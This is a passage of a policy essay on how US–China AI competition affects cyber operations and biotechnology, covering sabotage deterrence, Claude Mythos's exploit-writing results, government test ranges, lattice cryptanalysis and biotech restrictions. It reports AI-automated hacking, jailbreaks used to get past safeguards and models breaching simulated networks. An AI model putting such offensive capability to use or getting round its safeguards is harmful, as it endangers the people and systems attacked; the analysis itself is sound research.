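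The proposal is partly a forecast. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise suggests that a regime of threatened sabotage might arise by default.

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* objects that a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Rivals may also misjudge how capable a hidden system is, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes the same point. An attack may not stop the project either, because the owner can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere.

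Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the point where AI systems take over AI research entirely is a usable red line. They expect that stage to last months or years before it produces superintelligence, long enough for a rival to act. David Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it could last only days or weeks. The whole scheme depends on how long the stage lasts, which nobody can settle in advance.

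Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to escape sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat works only if the important decision-makers on every side already believe in it, and there may always be someone who does not.

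Escalation is the most serious worry. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja say critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from any race to superintelligence. They are partly right, but a government that has announced when it will attack may feel obliged to do so.

Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme, but the comparison does not help the case for it. Stuxnet slowed the growth of the Natanz enrichment plant for perhaps a year. Further sabotage followed, including an explosion and fire in July 2020 that The Intercept says destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant. Sabotage delayed a military attack but did not remove the reason for one, and in June 2025 the United States bombed Natanz and two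 other nuclear sites.

The Iranian case also suggests a drawback that people debating red lines tend to overlook. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM depends on pre-emption, so it does not need retaliation to work. The victim may retaliate anyway, as Iran did, and against targets unrelated to the original dispute. Each side would also need good sabotage tools for the threat to be credible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists sufficient sabotage capability on each side among the conditions for stability, and suggests that states could deliberately increase it. Such a standoff would therefore restrain AI development partly by encouraging a race in cyber operations.

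Some researchers at RAND want to make states less afraid of sabotage and sudden breakthroughs. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also rely on resilience, borrowing from the measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A state that expects to survive a rival's lead has less reason to attack the rival's data centres.

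## AI competition and the race in cyber operations

Governments were competing in cyber operations before AI models could write useful programs, as Stuxnet and Iran's retaliation show. Competition over AI therefore cannot have started this race, but it may be speeding it up.

The spread of AI competition into cyber operations may not count as spillover, because the two fields are barely separate. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company did not explicitly train the model to do this, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Repairing a flaw and exploiting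 it require much the same understanding of how it works.

Satellite programmes got their rockets from missile programmes but still had to add an upper stage and a camera. By contrast, a company that builds a better AI programming assistant also gets a better hacking tool, even if it never wanted one. In the inequality from the first section, companies competing over AI pay much of c, the cost of cyber capability, without any government deciding to start a programme. A government that wants its companies to lead in AI coding therefore has no easy way to limit the models' hacking ability.

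AI competition has spread to cyber operations only if rivals do more there because of what each believes the other's AI can do, and not just because tools have become cheaper.

### Mythos and the June order

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to organisations that could use it to repair software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, all based in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use. It said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

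Carlini and colleagues compare how often Mythos Preview and its predecessor could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The older model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask for an attack in the evening and have a working one by morning.

The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which performed similarly on many tests. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that a version called GPT-5.5-Cyber could find similar flaws and use them in attacks. OpenAI also started Daybreak, its own programme for defenders.

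On 2 June an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement in which the US government would examine new frontier models for up to 30 days before their release. A week later Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was modestly better than the preview, and on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force it and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, off the market. According to Quartz (2026), the government cited a possible jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), and Anthropic had to cut off both its customers and its own employees. The Wire (2026) reports that both models returned on 1 July, Fable 5 worldwide and Mythos 5 only for a vetted group of American users.

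Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6.

Within ten weeks of the Mythos announcement, the US government was treating commercial models somewhat like weapons for export. The June order dealt with who could use an American model and whether its safeguards worked, so it is not evidence that the United States was building cyber weapons to match China's.

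### The Chinese rival to Mythos

In late June, while the two Anthropic models were offline, the Chinese company 360 Security Technology presented two tools at a conference in Beijing. Tulongfeng searches for flaws in software, and Yitianzhen automates defence. The company's founder, Zhou Hongyi, said that a weapon as powerful as Mythos "cannot be held only by others". He complained of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could use such models to look for weaknesses in Chinese systems but China could not do the same in return.

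Red Hot Cyber's *China responds to the Anthropic Mythos* (2026) reports that Zhou also called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon", and The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* describes the company as presenting its tools in terms of nuclear deterrence. The comparison is poor in at least one respect, because a cyber weapon, unlike a warhead, can stop working when the other side installs a software update.

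The company said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, about 3 per cent. Reuters could not verify these figures. The unconfirmed flaws may also be genuine, since confirming a flaw takes time. Zhou conceded that Chinese models were 20 to 30 per cent behind American ones in basic ability, but claimed that 360 had made up the difference by combining several models with its own data and security expertise, so that they worked like a team of specialists.

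Earlier, in the spring, 360 said that its AI system had found nearly 1,000 flaws, and credited it with about half of the flaws the company found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest that 360 won. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* summarises an analysis by Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich. He thought the system was significant but less capable than Mythos, and more like Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the work. Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with one of the flaws that 360 said it had found.

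The evidence for Tulongfeng is much weaker than the evidence for Mythos. Anthropic's figures for Mythos were also only the company's own claims at first, and Anthropic has as much reason as 360 to impress customers. But the British government has tested Mythos, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, says the model helped it fix 271 flaws.

Insurance Journal (2026) reported on 24 April that 360 had been announcing AI-found flaws "in recent months", so the company was doing this work before Anthropic unveiled Mythos. At most, Mythos affected how fast 360 continued and how it described the results. Because 360 sells security to Chinese companies and government bodies, it would have found a famous American rival useful whether or not Mythos influenced its work.

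It is also unclear how far Zhou speaks for Beijing. He sits on China's top political advisory body, but he is a businessman with a product to sell. The Wire's article is a commentary by a technology entrepreneur, Pravin Kaushal, who writes that Beijing concluded from the American export restrictions that it needed an equivalent. Kaushal is inferring the Chinese government's reasoning from a company's speech.

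### How good are the models?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures cyber ability by the length of task that a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The difference is larger than it looks. Over a year, the two rates give

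2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 and 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

so the newer estimate implies about twice as much growth. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came in well above even the faster trend.

AISI counts a task as within a model's reach if the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time under a computing limit that holds back the newest models. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and both models completed nearly all of those, so the test can no longer measure how much better they are. The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5 months if any single earlier model is left out.

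AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general over the same period, using results from the research organisation METR. Cyber ability and coding ability were therefore growing at about the same rate, as one would expect if cyber ability is a by-product of coding ability.

AISI also has models attack simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network and would take an expert about 20 hours. The table combines results from AISI; from *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the Washington think tank IAPS; and from a joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

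| Model | Developer's country | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | United States | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested (April) | United States | 22 | 3 in 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | United States | – | 6 in 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | United States | – | 3 in 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | China | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 (July) | China | 17 | 1 in 10 |
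| Best American models (July) | United States | 28.5 | Up to 7 in 10 |

These networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and their designers had left a route open. In April, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, Mythos Preview could not reliably attack well-protected networks. Less than eight months later, two OpenAI models had overcome that limit. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder range with stronger security and no planted route. The two models broke through in every run they completed, but an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes the simulated victim as a company producing sensitive commercial research, which is a typical target for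 a foreign intelligence service. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help.

Mythos appears to have been a bigger advance in exploiting software flaws than in finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, most of them of the ability to exploit flaws, and puts the model 7 months ahead of the previous trend, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 or 3 months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 per cent above its 2025 level, but those organisations had also just received a lot of free computing to look for them. When Mythos examined curl, a heavily checked piece of open-source software, it found one minor flaw, and curl's lead maintainer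 saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

AISI's most direct estimate of the United States' lead comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The leading ones are Chinese. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. In April, CAISI, the American government's testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek's model was about 8 months behind, but that figure measures general ability, not just cyber skill.

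IAPS predicted that Chinese models would match Opus 4.6 by September 2026 and Mythos by November or sooner. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks in June, three months early, but was well behind on the simulated networks. Matching Mythos was harder. In July, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, but on a separate test of 41 flaws it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which the best American models achieved for an average of 20 flaws.

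The leading models are improving so quickly that the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. These tests also cover only models that their developers have published. A Chinese agency could have a better model trained for hacking, or could improve a public model in ways that AISI did not try. CSIS reports that most assessments range from China already having abilities like those of Mythos to reaching them in slightly less than a year.

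### What governments have done

The evidence that models are improving is much stronger than the evidence that governments are reacting to one another's models. The clearest case of military or intelligence use came before Mythos. According to IAPS, hackers sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's model, Claude, to automate 80 to 90 per cent of an operation in 2025. Anthropic discovered the operation and published an account of it in November 2025, so the attribution to China rests largely on the company's own findings.

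The case shows that one country's work on AI can help a rival's cyber programme even if the rival has no good model of its own, because the rival can use the first country's product. It also weakens the argument that a country must lead in AI to benefit from it in cyber operations, at least while a jailbreak or a false identity is enough to get access.

Since 2021, China has also required companies and researchers to report the software flaws they find to the government before disclosing them publicly. IAPS says the state passes some on to the software's developer and keeps others for attacks. Benincasa thinks this arrangement may matter more than whether 360's system equals Mythos, because each advance in automated searching would give the state more flaws to choose from. American agencies also keep some flaws secret after an internal review, but American law does not require Anthropic or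 OpenAI to report every flaw their models find.

The White House published its Cyber Strategy for America in March 2026, a month before the Mythos announcement. As CSIS quotes it, the government will "swiftly implement AI-enabled cyber tools to detect, divert, and deceive threat actors". This language is defensive and fits a plan the White House published in July 2025. CSIS says that the administration regards AI competition with China as inevitable and existential, and that nobody has substantiated this view.

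CSIS also repeats a report that Mythos was able to breach the US government's most sensitive classified systems within hours. If that is right, US officials have learned something about how to attack other countries' networks, as well as how weak their own are. The report does not show that they have used the model for attacks.

It is hard to tell from budgets whether AI competition is leading states to expand their cyber operations, because much of the spending is secret. Chinese official statements do not settle the question either. The Wire quotes Chinese state media on the "unprecedented cyberattack capabilities" of Mythos, which suggests alarm but does not show that the Chinese government has decided to expand its own programme.

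### Code-breaking

AI has also begun to affect cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Intelligence agencies have done much of the world's code-breaking, so AI results in this field could matter to states even more than browser flaws.

Most of today's secure connections rely on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them. Nobody has built one, but an agency can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once such a machine exists, so governments want to replace the vulnerable systems early. Many of the replacements use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their security depends on how hard it is to find the shortest distance between any two points in such a grid.

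HAWK, a lattice system for digital signatures, was a candidate to become an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key strength. The work took 60 hours of the model's time and about $100,000. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the strength of a system rated at 128 bits cuts that work by a factor of 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. HAWK was not yet in use, and its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

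On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers on lattices, based on results from an unreleased model. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum attack on certain lattices with extra structure, whose running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows much more slowly than an exponential but faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. An invented comparison gives an idea of the difference. For a problem of size n = 1,024,

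2^n = 2^1,024 but n^(log₂ n) = 2^100

The second number is still far too large for any computer, but it is vastly smaller than the first. How much computation the new attack actually takes depends on details that this comparison leaves out.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, examined the papers and found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two main American standards based on lattices. The group expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant systems. On 3 December, NIST, the agency that sets these standards, said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it remained confident in them.

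The same week, American officials urged a faster switch, though they said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The British cybersecurity agency said their reason was a separate set of unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). On that account, the officials were not responding to Anthropic's lattice papers.

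Like Mythos, the cryptographic results are evidence of spillover, because a company that wanted a model that was good at mathematics got one that could attack codes. But these events show no sign of one government responding to another. Anthropic published what it found, which gave every country the same warning. An intelligence agency with the same result would have had good reason to keep it secret, so there may be known attacks that have not been published.

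### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is at its worst when attacking is easier than defending and outsiders cannot tell which one a state is preparing for. AI meets the second condition, since attackers and defenders can use the same model to find the same flaw. The severity of the dilemma therefore depends largely on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

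Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to win in the long run. They compare AI with fuzzers, programs that feed software large amounts of random input until something breaks. Security experts feared that fuzzers would help attackers, which they did, but developers now routinely use fuzzers to catch flaws first. A developer can search a program before releasing it, and one repair protects everyone who installs it.

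Early results from the patching programmes partly support this. On 22 May, Anthropic reported in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Several partners were finding them over ten times as fast as before. Companies using a publicly available model on their own code had repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Mythos had flagged 6,202 apparently serious flaws in open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers. Independent security firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had repaired 75, or 14 per cent. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

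In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, points out that almost none of the flaws it found had been fixed, and objects that Anthropic will not release the details that would let anyone check. Anthropic has a fair answer about the repairs, since most of the reports were only weeks old and maintainers normally have 90 days. It also admits that the low number reflects a shortage of people to do the work. Anthropic later announced that it would steadily move its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

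A little arithmetic shows why the shortage matters. The number of flaws that somebody has found but nobody has yet fixed is roughly the number found per month multiplied by the months each takes to repair:

10 flaws a month × 2 months = 20 open flaws

In an invented example, AI raises the rate of discovery to 100 flaws a month while each repair still takes two months, so the number of open flaws rises to 200. Bringing it back to 20 would require cutting the repair time to about six days. In time the supply of old flaws should run down, and defenders would begin to gain the advantage. Anthropic and its critics could both be right if their claims apply to different years.

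IAPS doubts that defenders can keep up during the transition. It cites a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15 per cent installed patches monthly or more often. Hospitals and water companies cannot easily switch their systems off to update them. IAPS also notes that the known members of Project Glasswing make office and internet software, and apparently do not include the big manufacturers of industrial control systems.

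IAPS also reports that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and a working attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. This figure needs more caution, because most of the fall came before AI could write such attacks. If the average groups flaws by year of disclosure, it also exaggerates the trend, since the first attack on a flaw disclosed in 2026 cannot yet have come two years later.

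Low prices also help attackers. AISI estimates that a full run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Chinese model was less capable, but anyone can run it without a company watching for misuse. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the British and American testers from using it for attacks. A criminal does not need the best model to break into a badly run network. IAPS describes a single attacker who reportedly used AI in early 2026 against nine Mexican government organisations and stole hundreds of millions of records.

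After the December tests, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) stressed preparation, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI has changed the risks for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advises organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install security patches within hours. CSIS believes that AI can transform defence, but notes that the best results so far come from pilot projects and controlled settings.

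Some of this defensive work protects rival states too, which is unusual for defense and good for relations between them. When Mythos finds a flaw in open-source software or a popular browser, the repair protects Chinese users as well as American ones, whereas a missile shield over California does not protect Beijing. But until the flaw is repaired, an American company and its partners know about a weakness in software used worldwide, which is close to what Zhou complained about. Quick repairs would address his complaint better than any assurance from Washington.

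### How much of this is AI's doing?

China's rule on reporting flaws, the Chinese operation with Claude, the American cyber strategy and 360's first AI system all came before Mythos was announced, which makes it hard to explain China's actions simply as a response to the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Competition over AI in general is older than Mythos and could have encouraged all of these earlier developments except the reporting rule, as could the wider rivalry between the United States and China.

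Zhou's speech comes closest to being a document in which a decision-maker gives a rival's AI as the reason for a cyber programme, but it is a company's public advertising. Anthropic similarly says that the new cyber capabilities are a reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". Both companies gain if their governments believe them. The private papers that would show whether a rival's AI prompted a cyber programme are presumably secret. In Iran's case, what officials thought became known only through a leak from the NSA.

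Russia, Iran and North Korea all built serious hacking forces without a frontier model, so states do not need one to want cyber weapons. The models would probably have learned to hack even without competition between the United States and China, because companies everywhere will pay for AI that writes code. Much of the competition that produced Mythos and GPT-5.5 was between two firms in San Francisco. If the United States and China stopped competing over AI, those firms would continue to compete, though perhaps with less political support and more regulation.

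AI has made cyber capabilities cheaper and available sooner, probably by years for less skilled attackers. This is strong evidence that the two fields use some of the same tools. There is also evidence that AI complements existing cyber capabilities, since a hacking force that already has targets, stolen passwords and experienced staff can do more with a good model than an amateur can.

Evidence that the race itself has grown is weaker. A Chinese company has responded to an American one, and the American government has restricted exports of American models. Neither is a case of a government enlarging its hacking force because of the other country's AI. That may well be happening in secret, given both governments' record in cyber operations over the past twenty years. The public signs would be the Chinese government adopting tools such as 360's for its own hackers, or the American government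 reserving some models for Cyber Command.

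## AI competition and the race in the biotechnology industry

The AI models that can break into networks can also help design medicines. GPT‑Rosalind, a version OpenAI sells to research companies, combines GPT-5.5's skill at coding and using software tools with a better grasp of medicinal chemistry and genomics, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. But a medicine also needs a laboratory, a factory and years of trials on patients, whereas a hacking program works as soon as someone runs it, so better AI lowers the cost of competing less in biotechnology than in cyber operations.

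Biotechnology companies use living cells, or the molecules that cells make, to produce medicines, crops and industrial chemicals. The United States and China compete for the scientific and commercial lead in this industry, and American politicians call it a race. China's effort began long before the AI competition, though, and the US government has so far been more willing to restrict Chinese companies than to fund American ones.

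### What AI adds to biology

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a particular shape, and many medicines work by fitting onto a protein of the right shape. There are 20 standard amino acids, so the number of possible chains 100 units long is

20^100 ≈ 10^130

which is far more than anyone could ever test. For over 50 years biologists struggled even to predict the shape of a known chain. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, now does this accurately for most proteins. Other models train on the sequences of proteins or DNA much as a language model trains on text.

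Protein design works backwards from a target, such as a protein that a tumour needs, and a spot on its surface to block. One program generates shapes that might bind to that spot, another looks for a chain of amino acids likely to fold into each shape, and a third predicts whether the resulting protein would attach to the target. A laboratory then makes and tests the best candidates.

In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two of Anthropic's models did all the design work without human help. For a 48-hour campaign against 14 targets, they received 16,000 words of instructions and up to $50,000 of rented computing, or at most about $120 for each of the 420 designs, excluding the cost of the models and the laboratory tests. Across all the campaigns, two independent laboratories found that 354 of 1,320 designs (27 per cent) bound to their targets. On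 one target, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in an earlier open competition.

OpenAI published a similar result on 24 November. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests showed evidence of binding across five targets.

AI can also choose which experiments to run. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company. The model proposed mixtures for making a protein without living cells, machines tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. Scientific American reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months and cut the cost of the protein by about 40 per cent from an earlier Stanford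 benchmark.

The effect on the whole industry is smaller than these figures suggest. Suppose, for illustration, that a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test and approve. If AI cuts discovery to one year, discovery is three times as fast, but the total time falls by only a fifth, from ten years to eight. A country without the better AI could easily make up those two years with faster clinical trials.

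### Two commissions

American biotechnology policy borrows heavily from American AI policy. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) three years later, both through the annual defence act.

| | AI commission | Biotechnology commission |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Advance AI to meet national security and defence needs | Advance American leadership in biotechnology for security and economic resilience |
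| Members | 15, none of them serving in Congress | 12, including four serving members of Congress |
| Main report | March 2021 | April 2025 |
| Deadline | Armed forces ready for AI by 2025 | Government to act within three years |
| Money | Civilian federal AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026 | At least $15 billion over five years |

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the AI commission and then sat on the biotechnology one. The AI commission's members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. Jason Kelly, the head of Ginkgo, was the first chair of the biotechnology commission, and Senator Todd Young later took over. Both commissions therefore knew their industries well and had members whose companies could gain from the spending the commissions recommended. Adding legislators to the biotechnology commission was a practical improvement because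 they could introduce its recommendations as bills.

The AI commission had also helped put biotechnology on the agenda. Its 2021 report named biotechnology among the technologies in which the United States had to keep a lead, and Congress set up the second commission that December. The Covid-19 pandemic could explain the decision too, because it had just shown Americans how much they depended on vaccines and foreign medical suppliers.

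The three-year warning comes from NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025). The commissioners found that China was "quickly ascending to biotechnology dominance" after prioritizing the field for 20 years. About a year earlier, they had thought the United States was still ahead, but they now believed it was falling behind in some important areas and might never recover if it did not act.

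They base much of their argument on other technology contests. They say China will do in biotechnology what it did in semiconductors, acquiring foreign inventions, mass-producing them and then cutting off the supply. They call WuXi AppTec, a Chinese contract drug manufacturer, the industry's equivalent of Huawei. They also predict "a ChatGPT moment for biotechnology" and warn that if China gets there first, the United States will never catch up.

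The history of AI gives little support for that last claim. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and DeepSeek released a model that rivaled the American ones about two years later, despite US export controls on chips. A lead in biotechnology could last longer, because factories take years to build and patents exclude competitors for up to 20 years, but that danger would develop more gradually than the comparison with ChatGPT suggests.

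### More restrictions than money

The commissioners wanted the United States to innovate faster and to slow China down. Congress has done more about slowing China down.

The best-known measure is the BIOSECURE Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 as part of the defence act for 2026. Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act becomes law* (2026) explains that federal agencies may not sign or renew a contract with anyone who uses equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern" to carry it out. The law also covers federal grants. According to Sidley's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), earlier drafts named five Chinese companies, but the final text covers biotechnology companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, plus others that officials select using set criteria.

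If officials use all the time allowed, the ban will begin in August 2028 at the earliest, after the commission's three-year window closes in April 2028. The White House budget office must publish its first list by 18 December 2026, as Mondaq's *BIOSECURE Act* notes. Tiber Creek Group's *Fiscal Year 2026 NDAA* (2025) gives the later deadlines: 180 days for guidance, then a year to rewrite the contracting rules, then at least another 60 days before the ban applies.

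In 2023 President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. Congress wrote these restrictions into law in the same defence act that contained BIOSECURE. On 22 October 2026 Treasury proposed adding biotechnology to the restricted fields. The law firm Wiley notes in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* that Congress had allowed this extension but not required it. Final rules are due by 13 March 2027.

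Officials took rules written for chips and AI and applied them to biotechnology. But the dangers Treasury cites, as Wiley quotes them, are biological weapons, brain-computer interfaces, insecure supply chains, and foreign mastery of technologies useful to armies and police, rather than China's lead or lag in AI.

Owens and Bettelheim (2026), in *New scrutiny for China biotech deals*, report that the proposal covers buying shares, some lending and joint ventures but does not mention licensing, one of the most common ways for big Western drug companies to do business with Chinese ones. An analyst they quote expects licensing to be "largely OK".

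Members of Congress want to go further. The chairman of the House committee on China welcomed the proposal, complaining that American money builds up Chinese biotechnology while American laboratories stand empty (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026, *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains*). In August a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced a separate bill on biotechnology investment (Bergeson, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent “Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China”*). The defence bill for 2027 may offer another opportunity. The full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

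Spending has changed much less. NSCEB's *U.S. vs. China* (2026) compares the two governments, and its American column consists mostly of bills that had not yet passed. The United States still had no national biotechnology strategy. Congress had provided $400 million in 2023 and 2024 for a network of trial factories, but none of the three sites announced so far was operating. When the commission visited Seattle in August, business leaders complained about the gap between American research and American manufacturing, according to Jackson's *As U.S.-China biotech race heats up* (2026).

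Meanwhile, the White House's 2026 budget request proposed cutting funding for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal sponsor of biomedical research, by about $18 billion, or roughly 40 per cent. This one-year cut would have exceeded the amount the commission wanted the government to spend on biotechnology over five years. In 2025 the NIH also ended or suspended thousands of grants, and the health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

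Congress refused the large cut and kept the agency's budget roughly level. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, which accompanies the 2027 spending bill, still lists biomedical research among the "critical investments". So the country as a whole did not abandon the research, but a president determined to win a biotechnology race would hardly have proposed the cut. Most of these decisions came from domestic quarrels over universities, vaccines and the size of government, in which the race with China evidently mattered little.

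### China's forty years of plans

China's interest in biotechnology goes back further than the 20 years the commission mentions. In March 1986 four scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, then China's leader, urging a response to the missile-defence programme that President Reagan had announced three years earlier. The government answered with a national research plan, the 863 Programme, which included biotechnology among its seven fields. Missile defence gave China no particular reason to pursue biotechnology, but the scientists feared that their country would fall behind in advanced technology generally.

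China's long-term science plan of 2006 again listed biotechnology among its frontier technologies. Beijing did not publish its national AI plan until 2017. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, it issued a five-year plan for the bioeconomy.

China's 2026 five-year plan continues this effort. NSCEB reports that the plan lists biomedicine, biomanufacturing and brain-computer interfaces as priorities, alongside AI and quantum technology. In 2023, Chinese officials offered companies incentives to produce 32 useful molecules biologically, and in 2025 they announced partnerships with 43 companies to build trial plants.

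China's state investment funds have supported many industries, including biotechnology. At the peak in 2021, about 1,800 such funds existed or were planned, with a combined fundraising target of more than $1.5 trillion. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) concedes that many of them fail. It also claims that China is following "the NSCEB's playbook", although several of the Chinese policies it lists are older than the commission.

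Some of the growth figures need care. CSIS's *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report* repeats the commission's finding that Chinese spending on drug research grew 400-fold in a decade. That requires an average growth rate of

400^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 82% a year

which is possible only from a very low starting point. The figure is good evidence that China built an industry quickly, but it does not tell the reader how much China spends now. Clinical trials are a better measure. By 2024 companies were starting more of them each year in China than in any other country, after reforms in the 2010s that let scientists test drugs on people sooner. Many American drug companies now go to China for their first human trials. These reforms did more for China's position than any AI model has yet done.

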